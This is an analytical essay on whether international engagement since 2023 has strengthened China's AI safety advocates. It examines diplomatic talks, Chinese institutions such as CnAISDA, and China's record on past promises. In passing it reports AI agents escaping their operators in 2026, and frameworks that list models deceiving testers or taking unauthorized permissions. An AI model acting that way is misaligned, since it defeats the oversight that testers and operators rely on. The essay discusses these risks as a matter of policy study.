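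These two officials have the same priorities but disagree about a technical question, which a scientist can help settle. In this example, a government that wants growth needs safety advocates to find out whether the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, although critics tend to assume that such a government has no use for them.

Rivalry with America makes a testing rule more expensive for China. Suppose, using invented numbers, that falling behind America would cost China another 0.3 per cent a year if only Chinese firms had to test their models. The rule would then cost 0.4 per cent in total, and to be worthwhile it would have to lower the chance of disaster by two percentage points. Both officials would vote against it. If American firms had to test as well, the extra cost would vanish and the first official would change his vote. A government like this would rightly reject Amodei's September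 terms but might accept equal ones. Real officials also care about control, prestige and their own careers.

There is some evidence that Chinese leaders will accept economic losses to protect against a threat they believe in. From 2021 to 2023 they cracked down on the country's largest internet companies, even though the companies lost much of their market value. Air Street Press called the crackdown a power grab, which is part of why it is relevant here. The leaders gave up growth because they thought the companies had become too independent. They haven't yet shown that they would accept similar losses to guard against dangerous AI. But the Party couldn't stop an AI system that no operator can stop, so an advocate in Beijing can present loss of control as a threat to the Party's political control, without asking his superiors to value safety more highly than that control.

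Washington also fails the critics' test. On 13 September Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and that "a lot of negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers (Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*). The next day he told Nvidia's chief executive that fear of an AI takeover was a "hoax". After the September summit he said that the Chinese wanted to halt American progress because they were so far behind (Antena 3's *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI*). This mirrors the Global Times's complaint about Amodei. In Shenzhen in November he was milder, admitting that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful handling (Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*). Taken at face value, China's official texts of 2026 show more concern about loss of control than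 Trump's statements do.

Few people conclude from Trump's remarks that American safety advocates are powerless or that foreigners should stop talking to them. But American advocates, unlike Chinese ones, can sue, lobby Congress, criticise the president in the press, and wait for the next election. A Chinese advocate who disagrees with Xi has to persuade him or people close to him, and can't appeal to anyone else if that fails.

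## Can Chinese experts act on their own, or does Beijing use the talks for other ends?

Chinese advisers who can get their way only by persuading Xi also need the Party's consent to speak abroad, and critics of engagement base a second objection on this. They argue that the Party chooses whom foreigners meet and what those people may offer, and that it uses the talks to get things it wants more than safety. Critics can hold this view while accepting that Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi are sincere, and even that China's leaders worry about some of the same dangers. They also argue that Beijing has broken too many promises for anyone to rely on a new one.

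### Who may travel, and what they may say

Professors at Chinese state universities generally need their institution's permission to attend a meeting abroad. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had also told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that these people would give away information about Chinese progress, and that Washington might have an executive arrested, as in 2018, when Canada detained Meng Wanzhou of Huawei at American request. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, turned down an invitation to the Paris summit that February, though the former diplomat Fu Ying attended.

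That contrast matters for the empowerment argument because foreigners who want to share methods for testing models need to meet the engineers who build them, and Beijing has the most reason to keep those engineers at home. Former officials and policy scholars travel more easily, but they can't explain how a laboratory brings out a model's hidden abilities.

Those who do travel may have little freedom once they arrive. Chinese companies send delegates to study groups of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telecoms standards. According to an Air Street Press essay, China has made such delegates take their phones into the voting booth to prove that they voted as instructed, and has told them to obstruct a group's work until it accepted Chinese proposals. The essay was written to keep China out of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, so it presents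 the worst cases. Still, engineers under this much pressure over a 5G standard are unlikely to speak openly about the dangers of their employers' models.

Foreigners can also hear what they hope to hear. Suppose a British scientist thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a Chinese colleague really fears losing control of AI. At a safety conference, nine in ten sincere experts would voice that fear, but so would six in ten insincere ones, because their hosts expect it. On these invented numbers, hearing the warning should raise the scientist's estimate only to 50 per cent. The estimate should rise to 86 per cent if the colleague instead warned Chinese officials who didn't want to hear it, assuming nine in ten sincere experts would do that but only one in ten insincere ones. Zeng Yi's conversation in the People's Daily is therefore better evidence of concern in China than his signature on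 a statement that foreigners helped to draft.

American officials have long had similar doubts. Ryan Hass, the host of Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), has encountered scepticism about Track 2 talks both in government and since he left it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, defended them to DefenseScoop (2024) before he met Chinese experts in Thailand that May. He said the whole point of the talks was to have the candid discussions that governments might not be able to have.

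Supporters of engagement can go further than Shanahan and argue that state control is partly what makes these contacts useful. An adviser chosen by the state has access to the State Council that a dissident lacks, though the dissident might speak more candidly. If officials demand that the adviser report what the foreigners said, the report carries foreign ideas into the government. Beijing also picks some people who don't just repeat its line. Zeng had already signed a public statement about extinction when Beijing nominated him to the International AI Safety Report's panel.

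This answers the claim that experts controlled by Beijing are useless, but it doesn't show that the contact gives them influence. An adviser can report a foreign proposal accurately and still have no say in what happens to it. He can also leave out the parts that would annoy his superiors without the foreigners knowing.

### Regulators who can't refuse an order

Chinese regulators have no more independence than the experts. In November 2020 they halted the share offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. The offering would have been the largest in history. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised the country's financial regulators a few days earlier. If regulators act this quickly against a company that angers the leadership, they would presumably also leave a company alone if the leadership favoured it.

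Another problem is that local officials might hide bad results. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into air-quality monitors to improve the readings. A city that had staked its reputation on an AI laboratory would have a similar motive to hide a failed safety test, though current rules might produce few test results to hide. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, wrote in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that many duties depend on whether a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China. If it does, regulators can inspect its training data and algorithms. But no rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory during development, and a model that never leaves the laboratory could escape most of the scrutiny. Zhao noted that embedded evaluators are only a proposal in the United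 States too.

China can restrain a developer despite this lack of independence. The Ant case suggests that Beijing could stop a training run faster than Washington could, if Xi wanted to. The greater danger is a cover-up of the kind that Air Street Press described, because Xi can't stop a training run that nobody tells him about. Foreigners who rely on a Chinese regulator's word that a model is safe would be trusting the whole chain of people who reported to it.

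### Seven hours in Geneva

The talks of May 2024 are the critics' main example of Beijing using an AI safety meeting for other purposes. Biden and Xi had agreed at Woodside, California, the previous November that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. On 14 May, about nine officials from each side met for seven hours at a Geneva hotel (The Japan Times, 2024).

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. The White House (2024) listed six Chinese bodies: the foreign ministry, the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission office, MOST, the NDRC, the CAC and MIIT. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese delegation, was a diplomat who managed relations with the United States, and AI was one of many subjects he handled. Neither government listed any scientists from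 outside the state or anyone from its defence ministry.

Both sides explained how they managed AI risk, but their public accounts of the talks differed. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive". It said the Americans had stressed that AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy, and had raised concerns about its misuse, "including by the PRC". PBS noted that the White House spokeswoman did not say what kind of misuse. The Chinese account, which Geopolitechs published in translation, said the United Nations should be central to AI governance. It also said China had taken a "stern stance" on American restrictions, chiefly the chip controls that Washington first imposed in 2022.

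American participants have since given a harsher account. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four people who attended and said the Chinese delegation dismissed fears of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Center said the Americans took the presidents' mandate seriously while the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage", though he found them professional and courteous.

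The Americans disagree about why. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing tends to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. He also thought the Chinese were less convinced that human-level AI was coming, so loss of control seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that they were so uninterested or ignorant of the risks. He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, not by choice. The disagreement matters because Chinese scientists had something to teach officials who really found the danger abstract, but better information would not have changed what officials said in Geneva if they were pretending.

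Neither man mentioned in these interviews that the CAC had people at the talks, or that four months later the standards body it supervises published the first AI Safety Governance Framework, which included loss of control among its risks. Part of the Chinese government was probably already working on the danger that its diplomats called academic. This supports the critics' claim that the delegation followed a political brief, but it also means that Americans cannot reliably infer what worries Chinese regulators from what Chinese diplomats tell them.

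MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the talks drifted into trade and politics because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The official delegation lists only partly support this. Four of the six Chinese bodies deal with AI policy or regulation, and on the US side Chhabra and Center worked on technology policy, not on building models. The mismatch could recur. The paper mentions a July 2026 rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, to the new dialogue. He could speak for the leadership but would need engineers with him to discuss a test.

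Helen Toner, an AI policy analyst at Georgetown University, quoted in *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* just after the Geneva talks, proposed judging their success by whether they continued. Official AI safety talks then stopped for two years. But the delegation's focus on chips in May did not prevent Biden and Xi from issuing their statement on nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024. Sullivan called that statement "a breaking of the seal".

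### What Washington wanted from the talks

Governments usually negotiate for more than one reason. Before the Geneva talks, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China hoped to gain insight and influence from such discussions, and to look like a responsible power. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported that former American officials recommended AI safety talks because they would reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities to Washington. Experts on each side thus gave learning about the other as a reason to talk.

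Washington also had limits it would not discuss. An analysis on China-US Focus, published a month after Geneva, predicted that American officials would keep the export controls and resist joint technical projects, whatever happened in the dialogue. Beijing's suspicion of a trap has some basis. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, another former Biden official, who wanted the new dialogue to produce agreements that would "likely place some constraints on China’s development of AI" and would accept "modest constraints" on American AI in return. McGuire presumably sees this as a fair exchange, but a Chinese official could quote it as proof that safety talks are a disguised form of export control. An account linked to China's state broadcaster warned of this before the September summit, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

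Mixed motives do harm when safety work becomes a concession in another bargain, as Sheehan warned. Events in 2024 give some reason to fear this, but those of November 2026 are more encouraging. An American chip rule of 16 November required licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. It took effect on the 19th, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures, but the Chinese record of the meeting did not mention chips. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, citing Xinhua, reported that Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks.

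In 2024 China's record of a meeting on AI safety included a protest about chips. In 2026 its record of the summit didn't mention them, even though a new restriction had come three days earlier. Beijing may have separated chips from AI safety, but one omission doesn't prove it, and Xi may have wanted a friendly summit because he was the host. Center told WVIA that more Chinese researchers now take the risks of AI seriously and that the leadership speaks about them a little more openly. He still doubts that Beijing would put those risks ahead of its geopolitical ambitions.

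### Promises to the WTO, and tactics in the ITU

Critics who list China's broken promises most often start with those it made to the World Trade Organization (WTO). China joined in December 2001, after Premier Zhu Rongji pushed for entry against domestic opposition. Air Street Press claims that China still clearly violates many of its commitments to open its markets. The Los Angeles Times compares AI talks with China's WTO accession, and describes a pattern in which Beijing pleads that it is behind and wins easier terms, and Washington later regrets the deal. The US Trade Representative wrote in early 2018 that the United States had "erred" in supporting China's entry on the terms it did.

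China's record of keeping its WTO commitments is mixed. It cut its average tariff from about 15 per cent in 2001 to about 10 per cent within a few years, as promised, and it usually responds when it loses a case. In a 2018 study for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, Bacchus, Lester and Zhu looked at 22 completed disputes and found that China had moved towards greater market access in all but one. They favoured using the WTO against China, so they had some interest in finding that it worked.

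However, moves towards access can be slow and small. China had agreed to let foreign companies process card payments in its currency by the end of 2006. The United States won a WTO ruling on this in 2012, but American Express did not get its licence until 2020. The WTO awards no damages for the lost years, so delay was profitable. The broader American complaint is about subsidies and state-owned companies, where the rules are vaguer and breaches are harder to prove.

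China's conduct in the ITU supports a different worry, which is mostly that it tries to write rules in its own favour. Air Street Press describes "New IP", a design for internet traffic promoted by Huawei that would let network operators identify the sender and receiver of information and block its delivery. Air Street Press also objects that China backed a former Huawei executive, Rashid Ismailov, to lead the agency in 2022. Ismailov was Russia's nominee, and he lost heavily to an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin.

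A government that promotes New IP would probably try to build political control into international AI standards too. But Air Street Press concedes that many of these efforts failed because democracies organised against them, which they could do because they were ITU members. This is a reason to draft rules carefully in any forum that includes China. It is weak evidence about whether China would keep a rule it had agreed to.

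### The hacking pledge of 2015

The closest precedent for an AI promise is probably Xi's September 2015 pledge to Barack Obama. The two agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. Ordinary espionage was still allowed. The pledge involved software, secret agencies and activity that is hard to trace, as an AI agreement would. Washington had put pressure on Beijing by indicting five Chinese military officers for hacking in May 2014 and letting it be known that it was considering sanctions weeks before Xi's visit.

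The security firm FireEye counted more than 60 intrusions a month by China-based groups in early 2013 and fewer than ten by May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure had all contributed. Another firm, CrowdStrike, reported intrusions against American technology and drug companies within a day of the pledge. Both firms could count only the intrusions they detected, so part of the decline may reflect hackers becoming more careful.

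The improvement lasted perhaps two years. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and said the men had worked with the Ministry of State Security (MSS). By then much of the hacking had passed from the armed forces to the MSS and its contractors.

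The pledge therefore did not last, though it may have helped prolong a lull that had begun for other reasons. It worked best while American investigators were naming individual officers and sanctions were a credible threat. After Washington imposed tariffs in 2018, partly over the theft of technology, China had less to lose by breaking the pledge.

### Thirty years without a confirmed nuclear test

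China exploded its last acknowledged nuclear device on 29 July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty two months later. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, and it is not legally in force. China has still conducted no confirmed test since, though it has far less test data than the United States and has recently been expanding its arsenal. The halt has lasted longer than critics of Chinese promises would predict, and it limits something the armed forces care about.

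In February 2026 the United States alleged that China had cheated. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and had tried to conceal it by "decoupling", which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Eleven days later another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, cited as evidence a magnitude 2.75 seismic event recorded in Kazakhstan. China denied the charge.

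Outside experts could not confirm the allegation. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network, said its instruments had picked up two very small events twelve seconds apart, but that these data alone could not establish the cause. The network is designed to detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these signals were far below that level. Washington may have intelligence that it did not publish. On the public evidence, China has kept its promise not to carry out large tests, but nobody can say with confidence whether it has carried out very small ones. If the allegation is true, China broke the ban only at yields it expected the network to miss.

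### When a promise holds

These cases differ in what China would gain from a breach and in how likely others were to catch and punish it. A government that cares only about these gains and losses keeps a promise when the gain from secretly breaking it is less than the chance of discovery multiplied by the loss that would follow. If a government would gain 10 by cheating and lose 40 if discovered, it will comply only when the chance of discovery is above 25 per cent.

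With payment cards, everyone could see the breach, but China lost very little by it. With hacking, both *p* and *L* rose in 2014 and 2015, and *L* probably fell again when relations broke down. A large nuclear explosion is almost impossible to hide. The rule also applies to other countries. The United States has left agreements that no longer suited it, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

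Liz Truss was therefore right that a Chinese signature alone guarantees little. An unverified promise to stop training more powerful models would be especially weak, since *g* could be enormous and a training run can look from outside much like other data-centre work. Center advised American negotiators to make sure they could "test, press and verify" whatever China agreed to. Nothing in the record suggests that China would break an agreement if cheating was likely to be noticed and have serious consequences. Independent regulators are not a precondition. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some Chinese civil nuclear plants, although the Chinese bodies it works with answer to the government.

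Other promises need little checking because *g* is zero or negative. MacCarthy and Schonander read the Lima statement this way. Each president already wanted humans to decide on the use of nuclear weapons, whatever the other did, so the two governments only had to negotiate when and where to announce it. A promise to test models before release for the ability to escape their operators may be similar, if Chinese officials believe that an escape would hurt China first. Remler's colleagues could not persuade them of that in seven hours in Geneva. A Chinese scientist with test results from a Chinese model would have a better chance, even if the Party had chosen him and read his speech in advance.

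## Has engagement since 2023 strengthened China's safety advocates?

In July 2026 Andrew Yao told a closed-door meeting in Shanghai about his Tsinghua team's progress in automating tests of frontier AI. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that more than 70 people attended, including science officials from foreign embassies and delegates from Britain, the United States and India. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, organised the meeting. It did not exist when Britain invited China to the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, so safety advocates in China now have a platform they lacked then. The argument that engagement empowers these advocates is right only if foreigners helped them get this platform and the platform gives them some influence over what Chinese developers have to do.

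### What would count as evidence

A fair test has three parts. First, the advocates must have gained something that matters inside China, such as a post, a budget, the authority to test models or a rule that binds developers. Second, there must be evidence that foreign contact played a part, such as a foreign text they adapted or an institution they copied. Third, there must be reason to think they would not have gained it anyway.

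The last condition is the hardest to meet, because nobody can observe what China would have done if it had stayed away from Bletchley. Timing helps a little, since the contact can't have caused a change that began before it. Subject matter helps too. Foreigners talked to Chinese experts mostly about dangerous weapons and loss of control, so if the contact mattered, Chinese policy should have changed on those subjects in particular.

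Lists of encouraging events are a poor substitute for this test. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is one such list, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments stop it. MIRI set out to collect promising signals, so its list can show that senior Chinese figures have voiced alarm, but not how much influence they have. The list also cites the Carnegie Endowment's study of CnAISDA, so the two aren't independent evidence.

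### How CnAISDA came about

Singer and colleagues published that study in June 2025, four months after CnAISDA's launch. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. Social scientists call this kind of work process tracing, which means following a chain of events and looking for signs that each one led to the next. It can show that a foreign idea reached particular people in Beijing and what they did with it, but not what they would have done without it. Also, any interviewee who had helped to found CnAISDA had a reason to stress the founders' skill.

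By one account, a small group of Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risk since the late 2010s. Their concern first appeared in policy in 2021, in the science ministry's ethical norms, but regulators were then busy with "content security", which meant keeping forbidden material out of recommendation feeds and deepfakes. By 2023 Chinese researchers were publishing more work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Some of them later built SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions covering chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

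Chinese academics and executives were also joining discussions abroad. Several signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in May 2023, and some of China's best-known AI scientists signed an open letter with Western colleagues in Oxford that October. The Bletchley summit followed in November. Singer and colleagues claim that being included in these events made AI safety a legitimate policy topic in China. People of high standing had taken part, so an official who raised the subject was no longer raising a fringe concern. At Bletchley, the Chinese delegates also saw Britain and the United States announce government institutes for testing models, which gave Chinese experts an example to copy.

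Several Chinese safety advocates tried to set up an AI safety institute. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. That September, he showed a slide in a speech at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which is a literal translation of the present Chinese name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). There was no official announcement until February 2025, when CnAISDA was launched at a side event of the Paris summit. Ten jurisdictions already had such institutes by then.

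Its founders were Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two institutes under the industry ministry. It represents China in talks with foreign institutes and advises the government. Singer and colleagues found that several of its members tested models but it did not. Its website was only in English, and its telephone number and address were Tsinghua's. At the launch it circulated a proposal for scientists and governments to agree on red lines, and on thresholds that would give early warning of a "catastrophic or existential" danger from AI. The proposal was much more explicit than anything the Party leadership had published by then, but it was addressed to the world and placed no duty on Chinese developers.

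According to the paper, the government's support probably came mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions rather than from fear of AI. In its assessment, CnAISDA had yet to turn its activity abroad into safety policy at home. The paper still described CnAISDA's creation as a significant victory for the policy entrepreneurs behind it (people who invest effort and standing in getting an idea adopted).

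They also suggested that Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 might show the group's influence, because he called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. This is the weakest part of their account. China's Emergency Response Law of 2007, which covers floods and epidemics, already had chapters on monitoring and early warning and on emergency response, so a speechwriter could have used the phrase without any influence from CnAISDA. Officials' later actions are more informative. In late 2025, AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the consultancy Concordia AI, reported that a Chinese standard on responding to AI emergencies barely mentioned frontier risks.

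CnAISDA does show a trace of foreign contact, since its founders openly described it as China's version of an AI safety institute, and probably no one would have created it without foreign institutes for it to talk to. But its job is to meet foreigners, and China could have created such a body without any official changing their mind about Chinese models. It gave the advocates a platform, but it has no staff or money of its own.

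Singer and colleagues thought the ministry behind CnAISDA might be the NDRC, the economic planning agency, which other analysts place on the side of growth. This complicates the story of rival camps. If they are right, the advocates did not need to defeat the planners to get their institute, and the planners may have seen no harm in it.

### Invitation and exclusion

In November 2024 the network of AI safety institutes held its founding meeting in San Francisco without China, and CnAISDA appeared less than three months later. Analysts in DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpret the launch as an attempt to join international discussions from which China had been excluded. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, written after attending several side events there, also describes CnAISDA as China's response to the American and British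 institutes. If so, foreign governments helped China's safety advocates partly by excluding China.

The dates fit this explanation fairly well. Chinese panellists in Beijing welcomed the idea of a national institute in June 2024, a month after governments at the Seoul summit had agreed to link theirs. Yet exclusion alone rarely leads a government to build a counterpart. American law has kept NASA from working with China since 2011, and China built its own space station without designing it to fit into another country's programme. A government builds something that resembles a foreign institution, and gives it an English website, when it thinks other countries might include it, and the Bletchley summit had given Chinese experts reason to think so.

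Inviting China and excluding it probably both helped the safety advocates, so a government that wants to repeat the effect can't tell from the Chinese case whether its next invitation would help them more than its next refusal.

Official talks between Washington and Beijing can have done little to strengthen China's safety advocates. The talks stopped after the Geneva meeting of May 2024, and the May 2026 agreement to start an intergovernmental dialogue promised to end a two-year freeze, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. CnAISDA, the Chinese companies' safety commitments and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework all date from those two years, so any outside help for them came from multilateral summits, foreign institutes and scientists' meetings.

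### CnAISDA and its members since the launch

Singer and colleagues had named the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home. The results were mixed. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference, CnAISDA hosted the first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The organisers also released an action plan with detailed safety proposals, but Concordia's staff found it unclear how the proposals would be carried out. Three months later, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) judged in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that CnAISDA brought together leading experts but still faced obstacles in turning its ambitions into influence.

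CnAISDA's programme had become more technical by the Shanghai meeting of July 2026. Yao named long-running loss of control as one of three main risks, along with misuse and the erosion of people's ability to think. Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scale for grading how well an organisation manages AI safety. The organisers promised more research on testing frontier models and more work on standards. But the tests and the scale came from member institutions, and the organisers still described CnAISDA much as they had in Paris, as a collaborative network that represents China. It had apparently not become a regulator or a testing laboratory in the seventeen months since the Paris meeting.

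In 2026 Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, became chair of a new AI safety working group in TC260, according to AI Safety in China. TC260 is the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, and it also drew up the country's AI safety frameworks. Zhou's appointment is the clearest case since the 2023 Bletchley summit of a safety advocate gaining an important post in China. The post is important because developers sometimes have to meet a Chinese standard before the Cyberspace Administration of China approves their models.

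The role of foreign engagement is harder to identify here. Zhou runs a large state-backed laboratory that builds and tests models, so the committee had good reasons to choose him whether or not he had met a foreign expert. His vice-chairs come from the police, the national cybersecurity emergency team and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). They will bring their own priorities, and the police are unlikely to make self-replicating models their top priority.

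### Promises, thresholds and signatures

Four other results since 2023 often appear in arguments for engagement, and none is legally binding. The December 2024 commitments of seventeen Chinese companies clearly show foreign influence, since an industry alliance adapted them from the promises developers had made in Seoul. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes Scott Singer's view that they showed "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in both countries. However, an industry alliance can't fine members that don't act on their commitments. In July 2025 companies made the commitments again under CnAISDA's name, this time without DeepSeek. In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the original Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

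The companies have published few safety results since. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine had one by the day of release, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers.

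SemiAnalysis's count excludes any private testing, has no comparable figure for American developers, and starts more than three years before the commitments. It is compatible with Concordia's finding that five of ten leading firms had reported some safety results in the year to May 2026, because Concordia counts any firm that published even one result for one model. A better test of the commitments would compare the share of models with safety results before and after December 2024. The reported totals don't allow that comparison, but they make a large improvement unlikely.

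The Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote its frontier risk framework with Concordia and released it in July 2025. Its thresholds resemble those that developers promised to set in Seoul, which suggests that the idea spread to China. The laboratory's managers can drop the thresholds at any time, and other companies don't have to follow them. The framework could matter more now that Zhou chairs a standards group, because he can offer the group a finished text. No national standard has adopted the laboratory's red lines yet. If one did, it would be fairly clear how a foreign summit had led to a Chinese rule.

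The scientists who meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) sign as individuals and do not commit their governments. By October 2024, according to Singer, they were asking governments to agree on how to prepare for AI emergencies and how to convene their safety authorities. They also wanted rules to stop developers from continuing with models that showed certain levels of risk, and public funding for independent verification research so that countries could check each other's test results.

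The incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026 somewhat resembles the scientists' emergency proposal. But diplomats hardly needed the scientists to suggest it, since Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963 and AI agents had escaped that summer. The statements are also weak evidence that the dialogues changed anyone's mind. Yao helped to convene them because he was already worried, so his signature mainly reflects who was invited. If the dialogues influenced Chinese officials, they did so by showing them that eminent people from several countries agreed, and there are few public signs of this.

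Chinese experts have a small but lasting part in the International AI Safety Report, which no government has to act on. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was on the writing team for the 2025 edition, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists her among its contributors, along with Scott Singer. Singer can work alongside the people he studies and still be right about them, and Singer and colleagues were frank about CnAISDA's weaknesses. But few people know this subject well, they tend to know one another, and most of them would like engagement to succeed.

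*Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that contact now also includes a visit from the Chinese side. In October 2026, a delegation from Concordia, a Chinese AI safety group, went to OpenAI in San Francisco to brief technical staff and other employees.

### What developers had to do by the end of 2026

A binding rule would be the best evidence that the advocates had gained influence. China has several in force or in preparation, but few concern the risks the advocates talk about most.

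| Possible duty for Chinese developers | Position in late 2026 | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Register a public chatbot and pass content tests | Mandatory | Little; the tests are mostly political |
| Test whether a model helps to make chemical or biological weapons | Voluntary | Direct |
| Test whether a model can escape its operators | Voluntary; a mandatory standard on agent safety is in drafting | Direct, if the standard includes it |
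| Prevent a model from writing malicious code | In a draft cybercrime law | Covers cyberattacks |
| Report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities | Mandatory under measures of 2025 | Covers an AI accident only if it is also a cybersecurity incident |
| Tell the public about incidents | Not required | None |

No Chinese rule yet requires developers to test frontier models for catastrophic risk. SemiAnalysis noted that the latest version of the AI Safety Governance Framework lists the risk of models deceiving their testers or taking unauthorized permissions, but sets no mandatory requirements based on a model's capabilities. CAICT does run safety tests, and in 2026 it extended its benchmark to frontier risks. Participation appears to be voluntary, since ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an invitation to register. CAICT published its first benchmark results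 in April 2024, ten months before CnAISDA was launched, so it didn't need the new body to start testing.

Kwan Yee Ng pointed out in *AI Policy in China* that regulators could use existing tools, such as the algorithm registry in place since 2022, to address frontier risks if they became concerned. Concordia's newsletter reported that in September 2026 the CAC was warning about loss of control and AI in biology, the subjects foreign experts had pressed hardest. Officials now express concern about these risks, but regulators have not yet used the existing tools to address them.

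Incident reporting has gone a little further. Colville, now an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese measures of 2025 require organisations to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. The measures would presumably cover an agent that broke into another company's computers. They might not cover one that escaped a test environment without doing damage, though regulators would learn a lot from such a near miss. Colville also describes how Zhipu, now called Z.ai, took down a public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found. The company says it will publish future findings through state databases. The government and some safety advocates may therefore know more about Chinese models than outsiders can see.

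TC260 has produced a 90-page report that proposes eight new standards for AI agents, six of them for the next year or two. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, by Concordia's staff, found that the report concentrates on data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. The report also covers limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia's staff took as a sign of some concern about loss of control.

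Elsewhere, officials still rank that danger fairly low. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in a late 2025 report that human-level AI might escape control, but made this a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon.

Concordia AI's test results from 2026 are not encouraging for China's safety advocates. Its *AI Safety in China* reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The results show that two years of Chinese frameworks and promises had not been enough to keep up with the models. They don't show that China is doing worse than other countries, because the tests also cover foreign models.

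Engagement has failed most plainly on funding. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* found that independent work on AI safety in China has almost no funding. China has 539 billionaires by Forbes' count, but the 2016 Charity Law puts charitable work under the Party's leadership, and the rules make it hard to fund independent organisations. Graduates who worry about AI are still expected to get "real" jobs, and according to the article, this leaves the government to lead on safety. Technical research continues to grow, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has set up a safety department. But advocates who depend on a state laboratory or a company for their salaries can't easily publish results that embarrass their employers.

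### What else could explain the changes

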